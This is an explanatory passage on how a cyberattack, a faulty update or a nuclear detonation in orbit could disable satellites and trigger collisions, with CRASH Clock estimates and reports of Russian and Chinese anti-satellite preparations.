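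An attacker could also create debris without firing anything. Universe Monitor's *A new CRASH Clock measures the chance of satellite collisions* lists a cyberattack, a faulty software update and an exceptional solar storm as events that could make operators lose control of many satellites at once. Thiele and colleagues calculated that if Starlink's satellites had stopped manoeuvring in June 2025, one of them might have collided with something in about six days. A hacker who meant only to switch off a network for a week could therefore cause the same kind of damage as a missile, unless the operator regained control before a collision.

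Radiation from a nuclear explosion would permanently disable satellites by destroying the electronics that operators need to steer them. If it disabled a third of all satellites, in line with Lerch's estimate, and the dead ones were spread evenly among the rest, about a ninth of all pairs of satellites would consist of two dead ones. By the CRASH Clock's method, two dead satellites might then collide within about three weeks, or three months if only passes within 4.8 metres count. The surviving satellites would have to steer around all the dead ones.

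Major General Michael Traut, the head of Germany's military space command, said in 2024 that a nuclear explosion would be "more or less the end of the usability" of orbit. *Space Invaders* (Lewis, 2026) quotes him alongside two recent Reuters reports, which said that Russia was preparing in late November to launch a satellite with a nuclear weapon on board, and that in late October China had tested part of a system that could physically attack other satellites. Traut's description may be too strong for the highest orbits and for the longer term, since the radiation would fade. But thousands of dead satellites would remain, and those above 800 km would go on colliding long after radiation had fallen to a safe level for new ones.
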